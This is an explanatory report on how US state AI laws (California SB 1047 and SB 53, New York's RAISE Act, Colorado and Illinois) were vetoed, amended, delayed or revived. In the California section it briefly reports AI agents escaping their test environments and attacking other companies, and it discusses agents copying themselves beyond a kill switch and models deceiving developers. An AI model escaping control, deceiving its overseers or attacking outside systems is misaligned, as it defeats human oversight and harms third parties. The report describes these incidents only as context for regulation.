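# How State AI Laws in the United States Are Vetoed, Weakened, Delayed and Revived

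## At what points can a state AI rule be undone?

Most of the binding rules for advanced artificial intelligence in the United States are state laws. The best known concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, which legislators usually define by the computing power used to train them. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and the laws place extra duties on large developers, identified by annual revenue. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws of this kind, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models, including a biological weapons attack, a power outage and a large-scale hack.

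States took up AI regulation largely because Congress did not. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), a June Associated Press story carried by ABC News, described federal legislation as stalled while state lawmakers introduced more AI bills than the year before. Governors had vetoed or derailed many of the earlier, broader bills, and legislators were returning with narrower ones. Members of both parties have supported AI bills. The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Sarah Lightner, a Republican representative in Michigan, introduced a frontier safety bill. The federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS.

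These laws have effects beyond their own states because frontier developers offer the same models nationwide. When California requires a company to publish a safety framework, the company in effect publishes it for everyone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called the three similar state laws a de facto national standard. A governor who vetoes or trims one of them may therefore also change what developers owe to people in the other 49 states.

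Colorado's AI law, which has had the most troubled history of all, always concerned automated decisions about people, not frontier models. Legislators passed SB 24-205 in 2024 to protect consumers from discrimination by AI systems in "consequential decisions". The official summary of the act that replaced it, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), defines these as decisions about a person's access to, eligibility for or compensation related to things like a job, a home, a loan, insurance, schooling or health care. Such a law could cover a landlord who screens tenants with a fairly simple scoring program, but might not cover the developer of the world's most powerful model if nobody used the model for such decisions.

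### From introduction to signature

A bill goes first to a legislative committee, which can rewrite it, send it on or let it die. Bills that cost the state money usually also go to an appropriations committee. The full chamber then debates, amends and votes on the bill. The other chamber goes through much the same steps, and the first chamber must agree to any changes it makes. This can happen quickly. Colorado's replacement act, SB 26-189, entered the state Senate on May 1, 2026. Senators adopted five amendments in committee and on the floor, a House committee added a sixth, and on May 12 the Senate accepted the House version by 34 votes to 1. Each amendment was a chance to narrow or widen the bill, and people outside the legislature had less than two weeks to follow them.

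Once both chambers have passed the same text, it goes to the governor, who can veto it by refusing to sign. A veto stops the bill unless the legislature overrides it with a further vote, usually by two thirds of each chamber. *California is trying to regulate its AI giants* recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a frontier-model safety bill, in September 2024 because he judged it too stringent and one-size-fits-all. The legislature did not override the veto, so the bill died, but Newsom also asked a group of researchers to propose an alternative.

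Instead of vetoing a bill, a governor can agree to sign it in exchange for changes. New York regularly does this through a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes a newly signed law on terms the governor set for signing it. The New York Law Journal (2025) describes Governor Kathy Hochul as actively using this procedure, agreeing to sign certain bills only if lawmakers immediately revise them as she asks. She used it for the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, New York's frontier AI law. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed the chapter amendment making the agreed changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

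New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but state procedure gave the governor until the end of the year to act on it, which strengthened her bargaining position. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that speculation about a veto lasted until she signed the bill on December 19. During those six months, the sponsors had to weigh a narrower law against the possibility of no law, while technology companies lobbied the governor.

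### From signature to enforcement

A signed law does not bind anyone until its effective date. That wait was about three months for California's SB 53, the frontier law that followed the veto of SB 1047. It is a little over a year for the RAISE Act and was originally about 21 months for Colorado's 2024 act. Legislators allow this time so that companies can prepare and agencies can hire staff and write rules. It also gives opponents a favorable time to return to the legislature, because no company has yet built its compliance around the law and no consumer has yet used it.

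In that interval, the legislature can amend the law's duties, postpone its start date or repeal it. New York's legislature amended the duties. Colorado's postponed the date in August 2025, in a special session (a sitting called outside the regular calendar for a stated purpose), moving the start of its 2024 act from February 2026 to June 30, 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On May 14, 2026, a few weeks before the new start date, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the 2024 act and replaced it with a narrower one. The original act will therefore never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

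Many statutes leave important details for an agency to fill in through rulemaking. The agency cannot rewrite the statute, but it can decide what a vague phrase requires in practice, and a narrow reading may matter as much as an amendment. New York's amended act gives broad rulemaking power to the state's Department of Financial Services. In Colorado, the attorney general must adopt rules before January 1, 2027. The timetable in the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* includes several openings for outside pressure: informal comments until July 13, 2026, written comments on a first draft due August 11, and a public hearing on October 26, after a revised draft.

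Business groups have used those openings to ask for more time. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that duties under the rules begin at least twelve months after the rules' final publication. Failing that, Crenshaw asked the state to add a grace period or phase the duties in. Granting the first request would have delayed much of the practical effect of Colorado's new act without a legislative vote. The draft rules kept the January date, and Crenshaw acknowledges that the attorney general may lack the power to extend it.

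Officials can also decline to enforce a law that remains on the books. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, has done something close to this twice. In April 2026, with the 2024 act due to start in June, he stated in a court filing quoted by StateScoop (2026) that he did not intend to enforce it, or any replacement, until rulemaking was over. Then, during the rulemaking for the replacement, his office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies come into compliance. Crenshaw objected that such a statement does not bind future enforcement decisions and gives businesses nothing firm to plan around. The objection is fair, and consumers could make it too, since they cannot tell which violations the state will overlook.

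A statute can also soften its own enforcement. Until 2030, if a violation seems fixable, Colorado's attorney general must give the company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix it before suing under SB 26-189. The act also gives individuals no new right to sue. When a law has only one enforcer, much of its practical effect depends on that enforcer's priorities.

Courts are the last point at which a state AI rule can be undone inside the state's borders. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado over the 2024 act, and the U.S. Justice Department joined on the company's side. They argued that the act violated developers' freedom of speech. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that on April 27, 2026, a federal magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, barred the state from penalizing violations until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned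 request for an injunction. The judge had not found the act unconstitutional. Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for the pause because the legislature seemed likely to change the law.

States cannot control preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. If Congress passed a statute barring states from requiring AI developers to report incidents, for example, New York could no longer enforce its own reporting rule. Congress had passed no such statute as of late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) summarized the federal attempts to override state AI laws, which had come through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement.

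### Which of these changes are reversals

A reversal is an act by which a state blocks, narrows, postpones or repeals an AI rule that its legislature has passed. Concessions made before the final vote are ordinary bargaining, not reversals, because the legislature never adopted the stricter text. Sponsors often drop provisions to win votes. The RAISE bill at first included whistleblower protections, but an amendment removed them before the governor's negotiations began, according to MultiState. Illinois legislators also changed their frontier bill, SB 315, before passing it. They moved a start date from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under it, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5.

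Reversals come in five forms:

- Blocking: the governor stops a passed bill from becoming law, as Newsom did with SB 1047.
- Weakening before signature: the governor obtains narrower terms in return for signing.
- Weakening after signature: the legislature cuts back a law it has already enacted, or officials do so through rules and enforcement policy.
- Delay: the duties stay the same but begin later.
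- Repeal: the legislature removes the law, with or without a replacement.

Real cases do not always fit one form. It makes more sense to treat the RAISE Act as weakened before signature, even though its second bill became law three months after the first. Hochul had settled the second bill's terms while she could still veto the original, and that power gave her leverage. Colorado's 2026 act legally repealed the 2024 act but in substance weakened it, because a narrower law on the same subject replaced it. Weiser's promise not to enforce the 2024 act worked like a delay, although the date in the statute did not change.

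The definition also leaves out changes that governors obtain before a bill passes. A governor who threatens a veto while a bill is still in committee may get every change she wants, and the result will look like ordinary bargaining. New York's late negotiations are easier to see because the passed text can be compared with the final one. A state with few recorded reversals may therefore have a governor who rarely intervenes, or one who intervenes early.

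Some changes strengthen state AI rules. In July 2025 State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, amended a pending California bill, SB 53, to add transparency requirements for frontier developers and stronger whistleblower protections. Illinois took elements of the California and New York laws and added a requirement for independent audits. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that Hochul, who had narrowed the RAISE Act nine months earlier, had raised the possibility of further safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". A single bill can also weaken some protections and strengthen others, so it has to be judged provision by provision. Colorado's replacement act dropped several duties that the 2024 act had placed on companies, yet Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)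 describes it as focused partly on enhanced consumer rights.

A rule's reversal risk is the chance that, some years after a legislature passes it, it will not be in force at its original strength. This risk covers every stage described above, so a law that escapes a veto can still lose most of its force through rulemaking or lax enforcement. Most of the main AI laws are too recent for anyone to observe the later stages.

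### Where the main measures stand

In early December 2026, only one of the six measures below was in force. California's SB 53, which requires developers to disclose their safety protocols, took effect on January 1, 2026 (UC Davis Graduate School of Management, *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*). Three others are due to start on January 1, 2027. New York has opened registration for large frontier developers, and its attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Colorado's replacement act was still on schedule on November 20, when *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) described the act it replaced as "never implemented".

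Illinois will phase in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The act makes Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, a year after the rest of the act (DLA Piper, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine says the duty to maintain a safety framework also starts in 2028, which would leave mainly the disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules for 2027.

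| Measure | Subject | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Frontier models | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Never became law |
| California SB 53 | Frontier models | Governor signed it on September 29, 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier models | Governor signed it on December 19, 2025, and its amendments on March 27, 2026 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
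| Colorado SB 24-205 | Automated decisions about people | Governor signed it in May 2024 | Repealed on May 14, 2026; never took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated decisions about people | Governor signed it on May 14, 2026 | Main duties due to begin on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier models | Governor signed it on July 6, 2026 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |

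## Why did California veto SB 1047, and how much of it has come back?

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it singled out AI models by size rather than use and lacked a sound basis in evidence. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which brought back the earlier bill's disclosure duties, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The toughest parts of SB 1047, including outside audits and an emergency shutdown, returned to his agenda in September 2026, after AI agents had attacked outside companies. They were still proposals in early December, when Newsom had about a month left in office.

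### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* (Myrow, 2024) described it as an attempt to prevent AI-induced "catastrophes" by making companies test their large models. The bill's term was "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, and comparable harm by a model acting with little human oversight.

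The bill covered a model only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it and that computing would cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained another developer's model further, would have taken on duties of its own if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. No publicly released model clearly passed the main threshold in the summer of 2024, so Wiener was writing rules for the next generation of models.

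Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and have the means to shut the model down completely. The shutdown duty covered training runs and copies under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves, which mattered to companies that publish their models' weights.

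Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that harm. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. This was the bill's most demanding rule, because a company could follow its own protocol exactly and still break the law if the protocol was poor.

The bill would also have let outsiders check the developer's work. From 2026, an independent auditor would have examined its compliance every year. The developer would have had to publish redacted versions of its protocol and the audit report, and tell the state attorney general about safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill also protected employees, contractors and advisers who reported dangers, and required companies that rented out very large amounts of computing power to check who their customers were.

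The bill would have let the attorney general sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The bill also called for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and smaller companies.

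### What legislators removed, and who took sides

An Assembly committee amended the bill on August 15, 2024, partly as the AI company Anthropic had proposed. The committee removed the Frontier Model Division, a new state agency that would have overseen developers, and criminal penalties for lying to the state in safety certifications. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American negligence law, rather than give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The attorney general could still seek a court order before anyone was hurt, but could seek the large civil penalties only if harm had occurred or was imminent. These concessions weakened the later complaint that Wiener had refused to compromise.

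The Senate had first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Opposition had grown, mostly because the technology industry and several prominent Democrats had campaigned against the bill all summer.

Those Democrats included Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, members of Congress from the San Francisco Bay Area. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set rules for such risks. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the bill would hurt academic research and open-source development, since developers might stop sharing models if they could be held responsible for what other people did with them.

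Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill. So did Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, some of which opposed it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored it. After the August amendments, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it.

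### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, the day before his deadline, but he was open to other AI legislation. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) listed 17 generative AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days, on subjects such as deepfakes and watermarks. One of them, SB 896, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to study potential threats from AI to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties.

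Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them.

Supporters of the bill thought the danger lay in what a model could do, wherever it was used. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen can do so from an ordinary chat window. Newsom's description was also somewhat misleading about who would bear the burden. A hotel that built a booking assistant on a covered model would have had no obligations under the bill. The developer would have tested the underlying model, regardless of how many hotels later used it.

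Still, a developer would have had to meet the full set of duties even if its customers used the model only for low-risk tasks such as booking rooms. Newsom's approach suits harms that arise from a particular use, such as discrimination in hiring or lending, which Colorado's law addressed. It works poorly for a general-purpose model because the developer cannot know in advance how millions of people will use it.

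Newsom also argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Wiener replied that Newsom had faulted the bill in his veto message both for going too far and for not going far enough. If small models are dangerous, that is a reason to cover them too, and it doesn't make the large ones safer.

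Newsom's point soon looked stronger than the bill's supporters had allowed. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that competed with leading American ones. DeepSeek reported that the model used 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly one thirtieth of the SB 1047 threshold. The bill let a state agency change the computing threshold from 2027, but it fixed the $100 million minimum except for inflation adjustments. The agency therefore could not have covered a cheap, capable model like V3 without new legislation.

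Newsom's last major argument was that regulation should be based on evidence from a study of how frontier models were developing. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that California might have to regulate alone if Congress did nothing. Wiener called it absurd to suggest that a bill shaped by some of the world's leading AI researchers had no empirical basis.

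Both men had a point. Few people in 2024 could show that an existing model had come close to causing mass casualties, and the bill's supporters relied heavily on forecasts. But much of the best evidence about dangerous capabilities comes from tests that developers run on their own unreleased models. SB 1047 would have required those tests and given the results to auditors and the attorney general. By vetoing it, Newsom delayed one of the main ways the state could have got the evidence he wanted.

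Newsom's veto message may not contain all his reasons. Earlier that September, at a technology conference in San Francisco, he had said he was worried about the bill's chilling effect, especially on open-source developers. In announcing the veto, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. It is hard to know how much AI companies' opposition influenced him, because his public arguments overlapped with theirs.

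### Why the Legislature did not override him

An override would have required the votes of 27 of the 40 senators and 54 of the 80 Assembly members. The Senate had accepted the final bill with 30 votes, three more than needed, but the Assembly had passed it with 48, six short. Supporters would have had to win over Assembly members who had voted no or not voted, and persuade Democrats to defy a governor of their own party.

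The timing also made an override difficult. Legislators had finished their regular business on August 31, four weeks before the veto, and a newly elected Legislature took over in December. California's legislators had not overridden a governor since around 1980. Wiener had a better option, since Newsom had promised to work with the Legislature on the subject in its next session.

### The expert report and SB 53

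Newsom asked Li, who had opposed SB 1047, to co-lead the study with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June.

The group took no position on any particular bill. It recommended more public disclosure by developers, outside assessment of risks, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. It based this partly on the history of tobacco and energy companies, which had known about the dangers of their products long before the public did. The group thought computing power was useful for deciding which models to regulate but should usually be combined with other measures. In the final version, the group also noted that evidence of AI's contribution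 to weapons risks had grown since the March draft. Within nine months of the veto, Newsom's own experts had endorsed several of the ideas in SB 1047, though in general terms and with an emphasis on openness.

Wiener had already introduced SB 53 as a short bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute. On July 9, 2025, three weeks after the final report, he rewrote it. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the new version as an application of the experts' "trust, but verify" approach. This made the bill hard for Newsom to refuse. He signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

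| Provision | SB 1047, as the Legislature passed it | SB 53, as Newsom signed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing | Over 10²⁶ operations | Kept, without the cost test |
| Companies covered | Every developer of a covered model | Most duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Narrowed |
| Safety plan | Written protocol before training, public in redacted form | Published safety framework that the company must follow | Kept in lighter form |
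| Dangerous models | Duty of reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | No equivalent | Lost |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No equivalent | Lost |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Lost |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Kept, but slower |
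| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who work on serious risks; anonymous reporting channel at large developers | Kept for fewer people |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training costs, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | Reduced |
| Computing providers | Must check large customers | No equivalent | Lost |
| CalCompute | Planned | Planned | Kept |
| Models in internal use | No regular report | Regular summaries of catastrophic risk to the state | Added |
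| Reports from the public | No equivalent | Public can report incidents to the state | Added |
| Updating the law | State agency may change the computing threshold | State department recommends updates every year | Changed |

The biggest loss was SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its own safety framework and follow it. If the framework promises to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons before each release, the company breaks the law by skipping the test. A company that promises little therefore has few commitments to keep. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general argue that the promise itself was inadequate.

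SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train could have brought a penalty of $100 million. For a developer with over $500 million in revenue, the threat of bad publicity or of losing customers probably matters more than a $1 million penalty.

SB 53 made one important improvement on the vetoed bill by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their most capable models internally, which developers often do for months before any release. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) also highlighted a new channel for the public to report incidents. The law was modest enough to avoid a veto, and its clarity made it easy for others to copy, as New York did when Hochul rewrote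 the RAISE Act.

Newsom also undercut his objection to size-based thresholds when he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047. SB 53 puts its main duties on companies with high revenue, so it reaches fewer small developers than SB 1047, which he had faulted for ignoring small models. It also takes no more account of how customers use a model than SB 1047 did. One reasonable defense of SB 53 is that a disclosure law costs companies less and so needs less precise targeting, but this suggests that Newsom really objected to how much SB 1047 required.

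*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Cuéllar co-wrote, argued that the way California implemented SB 53 would affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

### The turn of 2026

In early September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a way for the state to certify "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems for safety risks. The Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks* called it the first framework of its kind in the country. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The laws prepare a supply of auditors, and a few days later Newsom took up the question of whether developers should have to use them.

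By then the politics had changed. In 2024 most large AI companies had told Newsom that strict rules would hold them back. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had since broken out of their testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development, and several other industry leaders agreed.

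On September 18 Newsom signed an executive order. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to state law on at least four subjects:

- placing independent verification organizations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers, for periodic audits and evaluations
- having such organizations verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers must file
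- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works
- widening the incidents that companies must report to include a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model

Kuang described the order as reviving parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed, including the kill switch. But it placed no new duty on any company. A governor can direct state agencies by executive order, but only the Legislature could write these requirements into SB 53. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reported that the order did not require a shutoff "yet". The order immediately set deadlines for carrying out the two new laws: May 1, 2027, for the criteria that verification organizations must meet, and December 1, 2027, for the steps on auditors.

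SB 53, the 2025 compromise, left a gap in incident reporting. It treats a loss of control as a reportable "critical safety incident" when it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that points to much greater catastrophic risk. An agent that hacks another company without hurting anyone may fit neither description. SB 1047 would probably have covered more of these cases, because it counted a model acting without a user's request as an incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured.

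Newsom chose four advisers this time, none of whom had led the earlier study. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists them as former White House chief digital officer Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study and Rob Reich of Stanford.

The resulting 85-page report, published on November 18, went well beyond the four subjects in the order. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarized proposals for the state to set baseline safety standards instead of leaving companies to write their own. Independent testers would examine models throughout training, development and use. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own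 successor without human input.

Some of the new report's proposals are stricter than SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a model. The proposals would also let officials order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Developers would have 48 hours to report critical incidents, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047 and 15 days under SB 53. Whistleblower protection would extend to former employees and to contractors. SB 1047 had included contractors, but SB 53 left them out.

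The report also addressed a weakness in the audits SB 1047 proposed. Each developer would have hired its own auditor, which would give the auditor a reason to please the developer. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The report suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies and revoke the licenses of auditors that lose their independence.

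Safety groups welcomed the proposals. In Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), which republished a release from Newsom's office, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI praised the report for including a ban on recursive self-improvement. The governor's own summary includes only a power to cap it, and legislators will have to choose between the two. Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation. He had helped lead the 2025 study for Newsom, but his support now reflects the company's position rather than an independent expert's view.

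| Part of SB 1047 | State law in early December 2026 | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Large developers publish their own framework and follow it (SB 53) | State sets baseline standards |
| Shutdown | No requirement | Developers show that they can shut models down; state may order it in an emergency |
| Independent audits | State must certify verifiers and register auditors (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Developers must undergo independent testing |
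| Incident reports | Within 15 days in most cases (SB 53) | Within 48 hours, for more kinds of incident |
| Whistleblowers | Certain employees (SB 53) | Contractors and former employees as well |

### New bills and a new governor

Newsom wanted to act before he left office. On December 1 he said he would issue another executive order the following week, this time to help agencies prepare for AI safety laws that the Legislature had not yet passed. According to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026), he told the audience at a Politico event that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the November report, but he did not name them. McNerney had promised a bill on safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and in October State Senator Josh Becker had announced one to control the pace of AI development.

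Newsom said that ideally the Legislature would pass the bills in a special session so that they could start sooner. Wolffe wrote that such laws would take effect immediately, but under the state constitution most of them start on the 91st day after the special session ends. That is still much earlier than the usual January 1 of the following year. However, a new Legislature was due to take office on December 7, and Wolffe thought it more likely that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra would decide whether to call a special session.

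The new Legislature received its first AI safety bills on its opening day. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described a package with safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reported that the bill from Becker and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI companies could devote to recursive self-improvement. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter, and the companies would file monthly safety reports for independent verification. SB 1047 regulated how developers handled a dangerous model but did not limit how fast they could build the next one.

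California's constitution normally makes a bill wait 30 days before a committee can hear it, so the first hearings should come after Becerra takes office in January. In November he called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and said he wanted standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority in law. He may still not sign the final bills, which legislators will rewrite several times. In 2024 the governor also agreed with Wiener's aims, as his veto message made clear, but vetoed the bill over its terms.

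The state can also act through the courts in the meantime. In the week Newsom released the report, Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. A court could decide some of developers' legal duties to the public before the Legislature does.

### Whether Newsom abandoned his own standard

Critics have accused Newsom of forgetting the case he made in 2024. R Street, a think tank that favors free markets and limited government, said this about an earlier executive order, N-5-26, dated March 30, 2026. That order directed state agencies to develop certifications for companies that want to sell AI to the state. These companies would have to describe their policies on matters such as "harmful bias" and "human autonomy".

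R Street objected that the order defined none of these terms and gave rejected companies no way to appeal. It also objected that the order would hold a tool that summarizes meeting notes to the same standard as one that predicts crime. Newsom had made much the same complaint about SB 1047. He issued the order alone, without the hearings, amendments and votes that SB 1047 had gone through.

The complaint about vague terms is strong because a company cannot tell in advance what would satisfy the state. The comparison with SB 1047 is weaker, because a company that dislikes the procurement rules can decline to sell to California's government, while SB 1047 would have bound developers whoever their customers were. Agencies could also set different requirements for different tools when they write the certifications.

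R Street's argument was about procurement, but the same test can be applied to the autumn proposals. Newsom had much more evidence to cite than in 2024. In his September order, he cited attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, and agents that had hacked companies, in some cases undetected for months. If he vetoed SB 1047 for lack of evidence, he was right to change his mind after such events.

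The incidents are stronger evidence that a problem exists than that these remedies would work. For example, an agent that has copied itself to outside computers might keep running after its developer pressed a kill switch. The order asked for advice on technical feasibility and likely effectiveness, but allowed 59 days for it. The 2025 group took more than eight months, and its recommendations were milder. Kuang noted that Newsom is likely to run for president in 2028, which gives him a reason to hurry that is unrelated to the evidence.

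Newsom's argument that regulation should depend on how AI is used has had less influence. The September proposals on audits would apply to every large frontier developer, including one whose customers use its models only for the most basic functions.

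## How was New York's RAISE Act rewritten after it passed?

Hochul agreed in December 2025 to sign the RAISE Act only if legislators later replaced almost all of its text, which they did in March 2026. The new text follows California's SB 53. It drops the legislature's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cuts the maximum fines by 90 percent. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained a state office with power to write further rules. Some accounts also blame Hochul for removing audits and whistleblower protections, but legislators had removed both before passing the bill.

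### The governor's third option

Chapter amendments give New York's governor a third option besides signing or vetoing a bill, but her bargaining power depends on a believable veto threat. The RAISE Act's sponsors had some leverage too, because the AI safety bill had passed by wide margins and Hochul would have had to veto it less than a year before facing voters.

New York uses chapter amendments for small changes as well as large ones. The first law of 2025 was one that added milk to a definition of surplus farm products, according to NEAFA's *New York 2025 Legislative Session Review* (2025). Because these amendments are routine, an industry that loses a vote in the legislature can expect another chance in the governor's office. In 2026 the legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would stop retailers from using customers' personal data to set individual prices. O'Donnell Solutions'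 *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026) predicted talks with Hochul's office about a chapter amendment "to address industry concerns", including an exemption for financial services.

The law firm Davis Polk describes the Assembly's passage of the agreed changes as a condition of Hochul's approval of the RAISE Act. The condition was political, because once Hochul had signed the act she could not withdraw her signature or legally force legislators to vote for the second bill. If they had refused, the June text would have taken effect 90 days after she signed it, with its ban on risky releases and fines of up to $30 million. The attorney general, who is elected separately from the governor, would have enforced it.

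Legislators probably keep these promises because they will need the governor again. She signs or vetoes hundreds of their bills every year and negotiates the state budget with their leaders. If they broke one agreement, she could veto the next disputed bill. The leaders who make the agreement also control which bills come to a vote, so a sponsor who regretted it could not easily back out.

### From the first vote to the second signature

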